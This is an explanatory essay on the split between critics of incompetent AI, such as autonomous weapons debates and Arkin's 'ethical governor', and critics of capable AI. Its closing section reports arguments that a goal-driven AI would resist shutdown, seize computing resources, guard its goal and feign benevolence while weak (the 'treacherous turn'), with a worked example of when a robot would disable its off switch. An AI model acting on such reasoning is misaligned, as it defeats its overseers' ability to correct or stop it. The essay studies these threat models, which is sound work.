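# How AI risk advocates split over harms from stupid systems and harms from capable ones, 2007 to 2026

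## Three groups and two kinds of danger

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed since at least 2007 over what makes it dangerous. Some fear machines that are given power over people but do the job badly, while others fear machines that do the job too well, either for an owner with bad intentions or in pursuit of a goal that nobody meant to set. The disagreement covers military robots, policing software and human extinction, and it has affected which laws the critics asked for and whom they were willing to ally with.

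In August 2007 Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wrote in the Guardian that armies were about to hand decisions over human life to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". In 2020 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, compared such weapons with far more advanced AI in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He wrote that early versions of both are dangerous because they are incompetent, while "later versions are dangerous because of their competence". Both men wanted governments to restrict autonomous weapons. But better engineering could remove the danger Sharkey described, if his sentence is taken alone, while it would worsen the danger Aguirre saw in later versions.

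Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone whose remote pilot decides when to fire does not qualify. The definition has barely changed in over a decade. *Armed military robots*, by Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013), described robots that "select and engage targets" once launched, and the draft under discussion at the UN in March 2026 covered systems that "identify, select and engage" them, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Sharkey said in Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* that these weapons are "not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots" but are directed by a computer. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, said in its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that autonomous weapons have now reached the battlefield, for example in Ukraine.

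### The three groups

Arms control campaigners are the academics and organisations that seek international limits on autonomous weapons. Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the philosopher Peter Asaro and the bioethicist Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) at a meeting in Sheffield in September 2009. American military plans had included autonomous weapons since the early 2000s, and governments were not discussing the ethical or humanitarian problems with one another. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for talks on banning armed autonomous systems, robotic space weapons and nuclear arms on any unmanned vehicle, and on limiting the range and weaponry of remotely controlled machines. Its central clause, that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people", applies however well or badly the machines would decide.

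Participants at a workshop in Berlin the following year adopted a longer statement by majority vote, and 21 of them signed it. The signatories expected the objection that a human decision-maker would make robots less effective in combat, and they welcomed that effect because it might help to prevent "the loss of human control" over force and war. So the campaigners feared effective machines as well as stupid ones almost from the start, although Sharkey's line about stupidity spread more widely.

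Much of their case rested on the laws of war, the treaties and customs that limit how armies may fight. The principle of distinction allows fighters to attack other fighters but not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to its expected military advantage. Sharkey told a London meeting in 2009 that robots could satisfy neither rule, as the BBC's Jason Palmer reported in *Call for debate on killer robots*. The natural forum for this complaint was the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014. That month, ICRAC announced that it had fulfilled the first part of its mission. The CCW has 128 member countries, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots'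 pact* (2026), and all of them must consent to every decision. In November 2026 they agreed to work out an instrument over two years, but Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) noted that they left open whether it would be legally binding.

Existential risk researchers study how advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Between 2007 and 2010 they were a small circle around the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. At that stage they mostly wanted research into how to give a very powerful machine safe goals, well before anyone could build one. They often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people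 can do, and superintelligence, which is AI far more able than people in nearly every field.

Near-term harm advocates prioritize the harms that deployed AI already causes, such as bias, error, surveillance and the abuse of workers. In 2007 they had no common name and hardly thought of themselves as a group. The legal scholar Danielle Citron wrote in *Technological Due Process* (2008) about government software that wrongly ended people's welfare benefits. She wanted citizens to be able to find out how a program had decided their case and to contest the decision. Lucy Suchman, at Lancaster University, studied how people and machines work together. From 2014, a series of workshops on fairness and accountability in machine learning gave these advocates a regular place to meet. They still make a demand close to Citron's, that whoever deploys a system should answer for what it does to the people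 it affects.

The three groups overlap. Suchman signed the Berlin statement, as did Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* (2009) is about how to build machines that behave ethically. Sharkey co-directed the Foundation for Responsible Robotics while he chaired ICRAC. Another signatory, Mark Gubrud, would belong to two of the groups in today's debate. He had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The paper makes an arms control argument about very capable machines. If advanced AI could automate a country's entire military production, Gubrud reasoned, rivals of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to start a build-up first, and at high levels of armament the advantage would go to whoever struck first. He wanted verification, transparency and limits on military capabilities to prevent this.

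Many of the people concerned also reject the names. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) criticizes nearly all the usual terms. It calls "near term" inaccurate because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and says the term can belittle people who work on them as short-sighted. It says "long term" flatters its users as far-sighted, and may be wrong too if failures of control do serious harm within a decade. It also argues that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing software is not a safety matter for the person it picks out. The paper counts many more than two camps. In *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender, one of the best-known critics of claims about all-powerful AI, objected to the whole idea that the field had split in two. "Near-term harm advocates" is therefore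 a label of convenience that many of the people it describes would reject.

### Incapable systems and capable systems

Harm from incapable systems occurs when people trust a machine with a task it performs badly, such as when a car's driver-assistance system fails to recognise a pedestrian at night and does not brake. Harm from capable systems occurs when a machine is effective at something people did not want, or at something a bad actor wanted. For example, a program accurately copies a young woman's voice from a video, and a fraudster uses the copy to telephone her father and ask for money.

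A rough way to tell the two kinds of danger apart is to ask whether a more capable system would do less harm or more. Better sensors would save the pedestrian, but a better voice program would fool more fathers. Autonomous weapons can pose both dangers, since one might kill a farmer it mistook for a soldier, or it might kill exactly the people on a dictator's list.

It is tempting to match incapable systems with the present and capable ones with the future. The match fails in both directions:

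| | Harm now, on an ordinary scale | Harm later, or on an extreme scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Incapable system** | Driver assistance misses a pedestrian | A faulty warning system reports a missile attack that is not happening, and nuclear war follows |
| **Capable system** | Facial recognition correctly identifies protesters for a government that wants to arrest them | A superintelligence pursues a goal that people did not intend, and they cannot stop it |

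Public argument mostly stays in the top left and bottom right cells, with near-term harm advocates in one and existential risk researchers in the other. The remaining two cells deserve more attention. Facial recognition that works is a present danger to protesters, and a campaigner who objected only to misidentification would have no complaint left once the errors stopped. The warning system example has a real precedent. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system with no advanced intelligence mistook sunlight on clouds for American missile launches, and it took a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to judge the alarm false.

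### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The table's columns are shakier than its rows. "Near-term" and "long-term" sound like words about time, but Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found four different questions underneath them:

- capabilities: whether to work on current AI systems or on much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether to look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further ahead
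- certainty: whether to stay with problems that people understand fairly well or to take on speculative ones
- extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or to give priority to the very largest

Each of these dimensions is a matter of degree, and writers slide from one to another without noticing. Prunkl and Whittlestone's example is a 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage, which defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. The faulty warning system fits neither label well. It is near-term in capability, since armies already have the technology it needs, but its consequences could last for generations and would be about as extreme as consequences get.

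This has confused some real debates. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think this focus on dates hid the real disagreement, which was over how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now.

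The labels also obscure research on the lasting effects that today's systems can have, for instance if software entrenches an inequality that later generations cannot undo. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own work roughly in this area, studying the later consequences of current or near-future AI. They classed the AI Now Institute in New York as studying the immediate effects of current systems, and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI as studying the distant effects of systems at every level of capability.

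They suspect that people divide this way partly because the most extreme harms tend to be the least certain. People must usually choose between trying to prevent the worst outcomes and working on problems that require less speculation. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, argued for the second approach by comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Moral views matter too. A person who thinks the worst-off have the first claim on help will probably work on discrimination whatever the forecasts for AGI, while a person who gives future generations equal weight has a reason to look further ahead. Expectations about the pace of progress also matter, because fast progress leaves less time to solve today's problems first.

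This scheme is better than the one it replaces, but its four questions don't cover whether the harm comes from a machine that fails or from one that succeeds. The capability question comes closest, but it measures how advanced a system is, and a system can be primitive compared with AGI and still be excellent at recognising faces. Two people could therefore give the same answer to all four questions and still disagree about the danger. Autonomous weapons are the obvious example. Prunkl and Whittlestone list the ethical problems of these weapons as near-term, alongside data privacy and self-driving car accidents, which fits Sharkey's line about stupidity well enough. Aguirre, however, saw the same weapons as an early test of whether governments could manage AGI.

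### Timeline

Altmann and colleagues supply the dates of the weapons campaign from 2009 to 2013.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2007 | Sharkey warns in the Guardian about robots that decide whom to kill |
| September 2009 | Altmann, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow found ICRAC in Sheffield |
| November 2012 | Human Rights Watch publishes *Losing Humanity*, a report against "killer robots"; three days later the US Department of Defense issues a directive on autonomous weapons |
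| 23 April 2013 | A coalition of organisations launches the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the UK Parliament |
| May 2014 | CCW members hold their first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, the best-known case that very capable AI could end human control |
| September to November 2016 | Etzioni, then Dafoe and Russell, argue over Bostrom's case in MIT Technology Review |
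| February 2020 | Prunkl and Whittlestone present their analysis of "near-term" and "long-term" |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute calls for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4; critics answer that it neglects present harms |
| 21 November 2026 | CCW members agree to work out an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years |

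## The case that machines are too stupid to be allowed to kill

When Noel Sharkey published his warning in August 2007, the first armed ground robots had only just reached Iraq. They were three miniature tracked vehicles called Talon-SWORDS, which carried machine guns, according to Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots*. The American armed forces had more than 4,000 robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, but most were unarmed, and soldiers operated the armed ones by remote control. But Congress had decided in 2001 that a third of military ground vehicles should run without crews by 2015. In December 2007 the Department of Defense published its *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007–2032*, which envisaged spending $4 billion on unmanned technology by 2010 and giving the machines more autonomy so that fewer troops would have to supervise them.

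An accident that October looked like early confirmation of Sharkey's fears. During a live-firing exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, an anti-aircraft gun swung out of position, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. Democracy Now!'s *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007) described the weapon as a robotic cannon that had malfunctioned.

The details don't fit that description well. The defence minister told parliament that the crews had set their eight guns to manual that day, a mode in which they aim the barrel and clamp it in place (Lekota, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). One gun jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left and fired 15 to 20 shots down the line of guns in under a second. An analyst at the defence publisher Jane's suspected a jammed shell and said it was "not a robot gone out of control" (Engadget,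 *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says*, 2007).

In January 2008, a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The link between the hand-control selector and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, and ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. The manufacturer had not told South Africa about an earlier pin failure in another country. The police also ruled out software and negligence, but Richard Young, a defence technology executive, was sure that someone had been negligent. He told Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, that the gun seemed to lack its end-stops, which stop it turning beyond a safe arc. Young had earlier told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times in trials, and that South Africa had automated them against the maker's warning.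 An opposition party later complained in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* that many questions remained unanswered.

The official finding is that a part broke, and the continuing dispute is mostly about who should have prevented the accident. Nobody has shown that the gun selected a target. The deaths are evidence that automated weapons can break, but not evidence for or against a machine's ability to tell a soldier from a civilian.

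### Sharkey's argument

Sharkey would have objected even to a robot that worked perfectly. He held that machines could apply neither distinction nor proportionality, the rules of war that protect civilians. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) gives the fullest version of the argument and identifies three things a robot would need to distinguish fighters from civilians.

To tell civilians from combatants, a robot would first need adequate perception. Cameras, lasers and infrared sensors might establish that something is a human being, but little more, and British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. The robot would also need a definition of a civilian that a programmer could write as code. The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the definition to common sense, and a 1977 addition defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.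 Finally, the robot would need enough common sense and awareness of the battlefield to interpret what it saw. In a 2008 newsletter article, Sharkey imagined a robot in a war zone killing a child who pointed her ice cream at it to share, because it mistook the ice cream for a weapon.

Some weapons could already sort targets in a weaker sense. Israel's Harpy flies around until it detects a radar signal, checks a database to see whether the radar is friendly, and dives into it if it isn't. But the Harpy cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft site or the roof of a school.

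Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and angle of attack that will do the least incidental damage. The American military already had software for this, called bugsplat. Sharkey wrote that if a target stood near a school with 200 children, the right software might mean that 50 died instead of all of them. The hard problem is whether to attack at all. A commander has to weigh the children's deaths against the military gain, and also consider whether the strike will turn the local population against the army. Sharkey thought this was a matter of human judgement with no formula, and told Times Higher Education in *Danger, danger* (2009) that "there's no software that can make a robot proportional".

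He added that nobody could properly answer for a robot's mistakes, since the machine could not be accountable. The commander who sent it might blame the programmer, who might blame the manufacturer or the officials who bought it, and any of them might say that the enemy had tampered with it.

Sharkey thought armies wanted these machines, unfit as they were, because the military had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction", as he told Times Higher Education. In his view, people saw progress in speech and face recognition and mistook it for intelligence. A former Pentagon official had praised robots because they don't get hungry or afraid and don't forget their orders, and Sharkey replied that the same was true of landmines and his washing machine.

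He thought the myth might lead officials to believe that robots would soon be able to recognise legitimate targets, and so to deploy them early and accept the civilian deaths in the meantime. In 2008 he therefore proposed a global ban until the machines could comply with the laws of war, according to Scientific American. By 2012 he wanted a total ban and named no condition for lifting it.

### Who answers for a robot's crime

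Robert Sparrow, who later co-founded ICRAC with Sharkey, had already developed the point about responsibility into a complete argument. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, and not because it has malfunctioned or misread the scene. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

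The programmers may have warned their customers that the system could attack the wrong people. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience will make choices its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land wide, and answers for it if they do. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer for the choice.

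That leaves the machine, which Sparrow argued people could punish only if they could make it suffer in a way that could move them to sympathy, or to remorse if it proved innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be as serious as sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

Sparrow thought military robots would be in the same position as child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be blamed. He thought this ruled out using them, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. An army that kills when no one can be held responsible treats its enemies "like vermin". Requiring a person to approve every attack would help for a while. But combat was getting faster and enemies could jam radio links, so he expected strong pressure to drop the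 requirement as soon as one country did.

This argument is in tension with Sharkey's. If a robot is "not bright enough to be called stupid", its errors are like stray shells, and the officer who sent it is responsible. Sparrow accepted this for the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. The gap in responsibility he described appears only when machines become sophisticated, and it widens as they improve. Engineering that made robots better at telling combatants from civilians would therefore also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for their errors.

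Critics have attacked Sparrow's argument from two sides. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. This seems right for crude machines, where someone bought, tested or sent out a weapon with known faults. It is harder to apply to Sparrow's bomber, which did something nobody in the hierarchy ordered or foresaw. The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Sharkey quotes, objected to the importance Sparrow gives to blame. They wrote that trials are only one way to enforce the laws of war, and that a fixation on individual guilt might block machines that would spare civilians. Sharkey answered that more civilians might die if nobody were accountable. Sparrow conceded in 2016 that his argument probably depended on a demanding idea of autonomy,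 and that some weapons then in development would not meet it.

### Arkin's reply

The most prominent opponent of this argument was Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Governing lethal behavior* (Arkin, 2008) described a control system that would keep a robot's use of lethal force within the laws of war. The US Army Research Office paid for the work. The publisher of his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* quotes his hypothesis that intelligent robots "can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can".

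Arkin's best reason was that a robot has no life to protect. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot, because waiting could be fatal. A commander can let a robot wait, even if that means losing it. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin adds that robots would eventually have better sensors than people and could combine information from more sources in less time. They would feel no anger or panic. They also need not share the human habit of fitting new information to what they already expect, which Arkin thought had contributed to the disaster in 1988 when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner. A robot in a mixed unit might also report its human colleagues' abuses, and its presence alone might discourage them.

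He paired these hopes with evidence about soldiers. In 2006 the US Army Surgeon General reported on the attitudes of American troops in Iraq:

| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |

About a tenth of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Arkin concluded that it was unrealistic to expect ordinary people to follow the laws of war in the horror of battle, even after training.

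Arkin's design included what he called an ethical governor, software that would check a proposed attack against constraints written in formal logic. When the governor intervened, it would make the robot plan again and would warn the operator of a possible violation, according to *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan.

Sharkey thought the governor's name was misleading. The governor could not itself tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank, and relied on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. He was especially critical of a component that Arkin called guilt. This was a number that rose when a human told the robot it had committed a violation. Once the number passed a threshold, the robot would stop firing. Sharkey compared it to a thermostat and suggested calling it a "weapons disabler". He argued that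 words like "guilt" and "humane" lead officials to credit machines with understanding they don't have.

He was right about the vocabulary and right that the governor did nothing to solve the problem of perception. But his criticism does not settle Arkin's hypothesis, because a robot could kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier without understanding anything or feeling guilt.

### What the two men disagreed about

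They hardly disagreed about the machines of their day. Arkin listed telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining", and wrote that it was too early to know whether his project would succeed.

Sharkey and Arkin disagreed about what machines would eventually be able to do. Sharkey accepted that machines might gain some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within the next fifty years. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be beyond any computer, though he admitted in a footnote that some unforeseen event could change his mind. Arkin thought robots would likely outdo soldiers eventually, since machines were already faster, stronger and better at chess than humans.

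They also disagreed about the burden of proof. Sharkey wanted a ban first, because he thought it irresponsible to risk civilian lives on a capability for which there was no evidence. Arkin assumed that wars would continue and that armies would use autonomous robots in them. He therefore argued that a robot only had to be better than the soldier it replaced, and that giving up on the research would also lead to civilian deaths. Sharkey saw soldiers' misconduct as a reason to spend money on studying where their ethical reasoning fails and on training them better, but not as evidence that a machine would act more ethically.

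Nine years after his first paper, Sparrow returned to this exchange in *Robots and respect* (2016). He accepts that soldiers behave badly but questions whether they set the right standard. In his example, a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by saying that others typically kill three. He argues that only someone who cares solely about the number of dead civilians could send out a machine that was bound to break the rules. This is a serious reply to Arkin, although civilians would die if armies held out for perfection. Sparrow also considers the claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to attacks by the Pakistani army. He says that people who must choose between two ways of being put in danger have hardly consented to either.

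### An illustrative crowd

A targeting system that seems accurate can still flag mostly civilians. In a hypothetical crowd of 1,000 people, 10 are fighters and 990 are civilians. A system that correctly flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians would flag between nine and ten fighters and about 50 civilians, so 84% of the people it flags would be civilians.

The reason is that civilians vastly outnumber fighters, so even a small error rate produces many mistakes. If a fraction *p* of the crowd are fighters, *d* is the share of fighters the system detects and *f* is the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then the share of civilians among the people it marks is:

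*f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*)

Now change one number at a time:

| Fighters in a crowd of 1,000 | Civilians wrongly flagged | People marked | Share who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | about 59 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 10 | 9% |
| 900 | 5% | 860 | 0.6% |

In the second row, the engineers have cut the false alarm rate to a fiftieth, and the system marks about one civilian. If soldiers at the same spot would wrongly pick out 1% of the civilians, or about ten, then the first system makes five times as many of these mistakes as the soldiers and the second makes a tenth as many. Anyone who opposed the machine only because it made more mistakes than people would then have to support it.

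The third row uses the poor system again, but in a place with few civilians. Sparrow sides with Arkin on a similar point. Anti-submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on air defences usually take place with few civilian objects nearby, and military objects often have a distinctive shape or radar signature. By 2016, some systems could already reliably tell military objects from civilian ones in such settings. Sparrow therefore rejected the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, though he agreed with Sharkey about cities and insurgencies. But even at sea, a machine might not notice that a ship is too badly damaged to fight.

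The example leaves out much of what worried Sharkey. It assumes that somebody knows who counts as one of the 10 fighters, although he said the law does not supply that definition, and it doesn't ask whether an attack would be worth the civilian deaths. A low false alarm rate would not answer either objection. But objections about perception alone can become outdated, and some have. In 2008 Scientific American illustrated the limits of computers by their inability to pick a cow out of a barnyard scene, which ordinary image software now does easily. People still make this kind of argument, and the AI company Anthropic relied on a version of it in 2026.

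### Human dignity as a replacement

By 2019 some supporters of a ban wanted to emphasize other arguments. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, agree that machines could not yet distinguish civilians from combatants. But they warn that this argument has a "possible expiration date" and keeps drawing campaigners into disputes about a future technological fix. Campaigners had borrowed it from their successful efforts against landmines and cluster munitions. The argument invites governments to settle for restrictions, such as allowing the weapons only on the high seas. It also implies that there is nothing wrong with using a machine to kill soldiers, as long as it spares everyone else.

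Rosert and Sauer propose an argument from human dignity instead. A machine has no conception of what it means to take a life, so the person it kills, whether soldier or civilian, becomes a data point in an automated process. They trace the idea to the German constitutional principle that nobody may treat a human being as an object. They answer the objection that the victim is equally dead either way by arguing that whether a human or a machine kills also matters to the society that does the killing. If no soldier has to carry the burden of having killed, that society may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms.

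A more accurate robot would not weaken the argument from dignity. Critics usually object that nobody agrees on what dignity means. Rosert and Sauer respond that the laws of war already depend on vague ideas, such as "civilian", proportionality and unnecessary suffering. That is fair, but lawyers have had to make those ideas usable. Under Red Cross guidelines, for example, a civilian becomes a legitimate target only if their actions do enough military harm, cause it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Dignity would need similar guidelines before a soldier or a court could apply it.

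In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield who also supports a ban, shows how hard that would be. She found that some writers treat dignity as something no one can lose, while others think humiliation takes it away. Writers sometimes describe it as a human right and sometimes as the foundation of all human rights. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher ties it to a short list of individual rights, including freedom from severe humiliation and a minimum quality of life. On this reading, autonomous weapons do threaten dignity, mainly because civilians would live in dread of them, but so do remotely piloted drones and missiles.

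This objection is more damaging than the charge of vagueness. If all killing in war violates dignity, or all weapons that cause extreme suffering do, the argument gives no special reason to ban autonomous weapons unless that reason is that a machine makes the decision. Amanda Sharkey grants that this idea provokes a strong reaction and is useful in a campaign, but she would use it only alongside other arguments. She still finds the argument that machines cannot do the job most convincing. She does not expect it to stop applying, because she doubts that machines will ever acquire the moral understanding that distinction and proportionality require. Her case is strongest for proportionality. It is weaker for simply recognising fighters, since a system without moral understanding might still make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

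The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raised a practical difficulty in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*. Armies will probably prefer weapons that can switch between remote control and autonomy. When such a weapon kills someone, outsiders will not know which mode it was in, or therefore whether it violated anyone's dignity. Baker concedes that a secret violation is still a violation, but he finds it an odd basis for rules of war, which mostly aim to limit physical harm. He also notes that the moral sense of "dignity" is recent and largely Western, and that China's submissions to the UN talks made essentially all the usual objections to these weapons except the one about dignity.

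Sparrow offers the most careful defence and admits the most about its limits. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, a person must treat an enemy as a fellow human being, in a relationship between two people. If a robot decides whom to kill, the victim has no person to be in that relationship with. But this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If it is merely a tool, the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it, much as it is when an officer fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates without knowing who is there.

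Sparrow relies on convention for that case. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on shared custom. He cites a survey in which many people were hostile to the idea of robots killing humans, and takes it as a sign that most people already consider such a death degrading. A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the moral distinction he draws between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

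Sparrow admits that a case built on convention is much weaker than critics of the weapons might like, though he thinks it strong enough to support a treaty. The dignity argument could also lose its force, because conventions can change. Rosert and Sauer cite polls in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. Better sensors would not answer these people's objections, but they could get used to the weapons.

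## The case that danger grows with capability, and its first sceptics

On 9 September 2007, a month after Sharkey's article, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a different danger to an audience in San Francisco: software that could rewrite and improve itself (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro, 2007). In the accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that such systems would show four "natural drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He thought the best of these traits might bring peace and prosperity, and likened the worst to those of human psychopaths.

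In March 2008 Omohundro gave a ten-minute version of his argument at a workshop in Memphis. Arkin had spoken there about the ethics of military robots, and had ended by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines instead. Omohundro replied, according to *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), that even a chess robot could do harm, because unless its designers were very careful it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

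### The chess robot and its off switch

Omohundro called a system intelligent if it has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. His argument applied regardless of what the goal was or how engineers built the system. A robot whose goal is to win chess games can't win any while switched off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off. Extra computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them, if necessary by breaking into other people's machines. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because it would win fewer chess games if it came to prefer draughts.

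A system would benefit especially from improving its own software, since a better algorithm helps in every later game. Omohundro expected a capable system to treat any barrier to this as a problem to solve. He thought trying to prevent self-improvement was hopeless, and pointed out that people spend $8 billion a year on improving themselves. That comparison is weak, because people's desire to improve themselves doesn't show that engineers couldn't prevent a machine from doing so.

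Omohundro took the more formal part of his case from economics. An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste everything it has. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets and never end up better off. To avoid such losses, an agent must behave as if it gave every outcome a score and chose the action with the highest expected score. He thought a machine that examined its own design would try to remove all its mistakes, not just those its rivals noticed and exploited.

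A robot's ability can determine whether it resists being switched off, as an invented example shows. Suppose the robot expects to win 5,000 more games if nobody interferes, and there is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off tonight. If it does nothing, it can expect 4,000 wins. Trying to disable the switch would take as long as five games, and if the attempt failed, the owner would switch the robot off for good. The attempt is therefore worth 4,995 wins multiplied by its chance of success. A robot with an even chance would expect about 2,500 wins from trying, so it would leave the switch alone. A robot with the same goal but a better than roughly 80% chance of success would try to disable it.

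The owner of the clumsy robot would see an obedient machine and might conclude it was safe. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, expected AIs with many different goals to imitate benevolence while they were weak. Bostrom later called the moment when the imitation stops the "treacherous turn".

The example also shows where designers could intervene. A robot whose only goal was to win its current game would have little reason to avoid being switched off tonight, and one that ranked its owner's wishes above winning would leave the switch alone however skilled it was. Omohundro did not deny this. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) says in its abstract that intelligent systems will need careful design to avoid behaving harmfully, so the argument is more a warning to engineers than a forecast about every machine.

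### Harm without malice

Yudkowsky developed a broader version in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) said he could find no major works on the subject to cite. He thought the greatest danger was that people would decide too early that they understood AI.

In Yudkowsky's account, a powerful AI would not need to feel anything about people to destroy them, because they are made of atoms that it could use for something else. Salamon compared this to the way humans paved over forests without hating trees. Yudkowsky thought people misunderstood the danger when they imagined an AI with human motives, such as hatred. He saw the same mistake in old science fiction magazines, which showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, though a giant insect would have no reason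 to find a woman attractive.

Yudkowsky did not think that an AI's power alone proved it dangerous. He gave the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" to the argument that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. This argument ignores whether the superintelligence would have a motive to bake them. He made the same criticism of people who say that AI will wipe out humanity because it could. If Omohundro's drives are real, they supply the missing motive.

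Yudkowsky also thought people underrate intelligence because the word makes them think of a clever professor. They assume that anyone with a gun could defeat it, and forget that human intelligence invented guns. Humans defeated lions without matching their claws or teeth, and a machine might likewise find methods its opponents had not considered.

Yudkowsky divided the ways of failing to build a safe AI into two overlapping kinds. In a technical failure, the AI doesn't work as its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, the builders get what they wanted, but it turns out to be the wrong thing. The technical failure he feared was that researchers would keep adding algorithms that worked until they had a highly effective machine, and would believe it was friendly without deeply understanding the combined system. People who object to opaque software in welfare offices make much the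 same complaint about its buyers, who trust a system they don't understand, so his argument is closer to the complaints about stupid machines than either side usually admitted.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the argument the form most people now know. His first claim, the orthogonality thesis, was that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goal it might have. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

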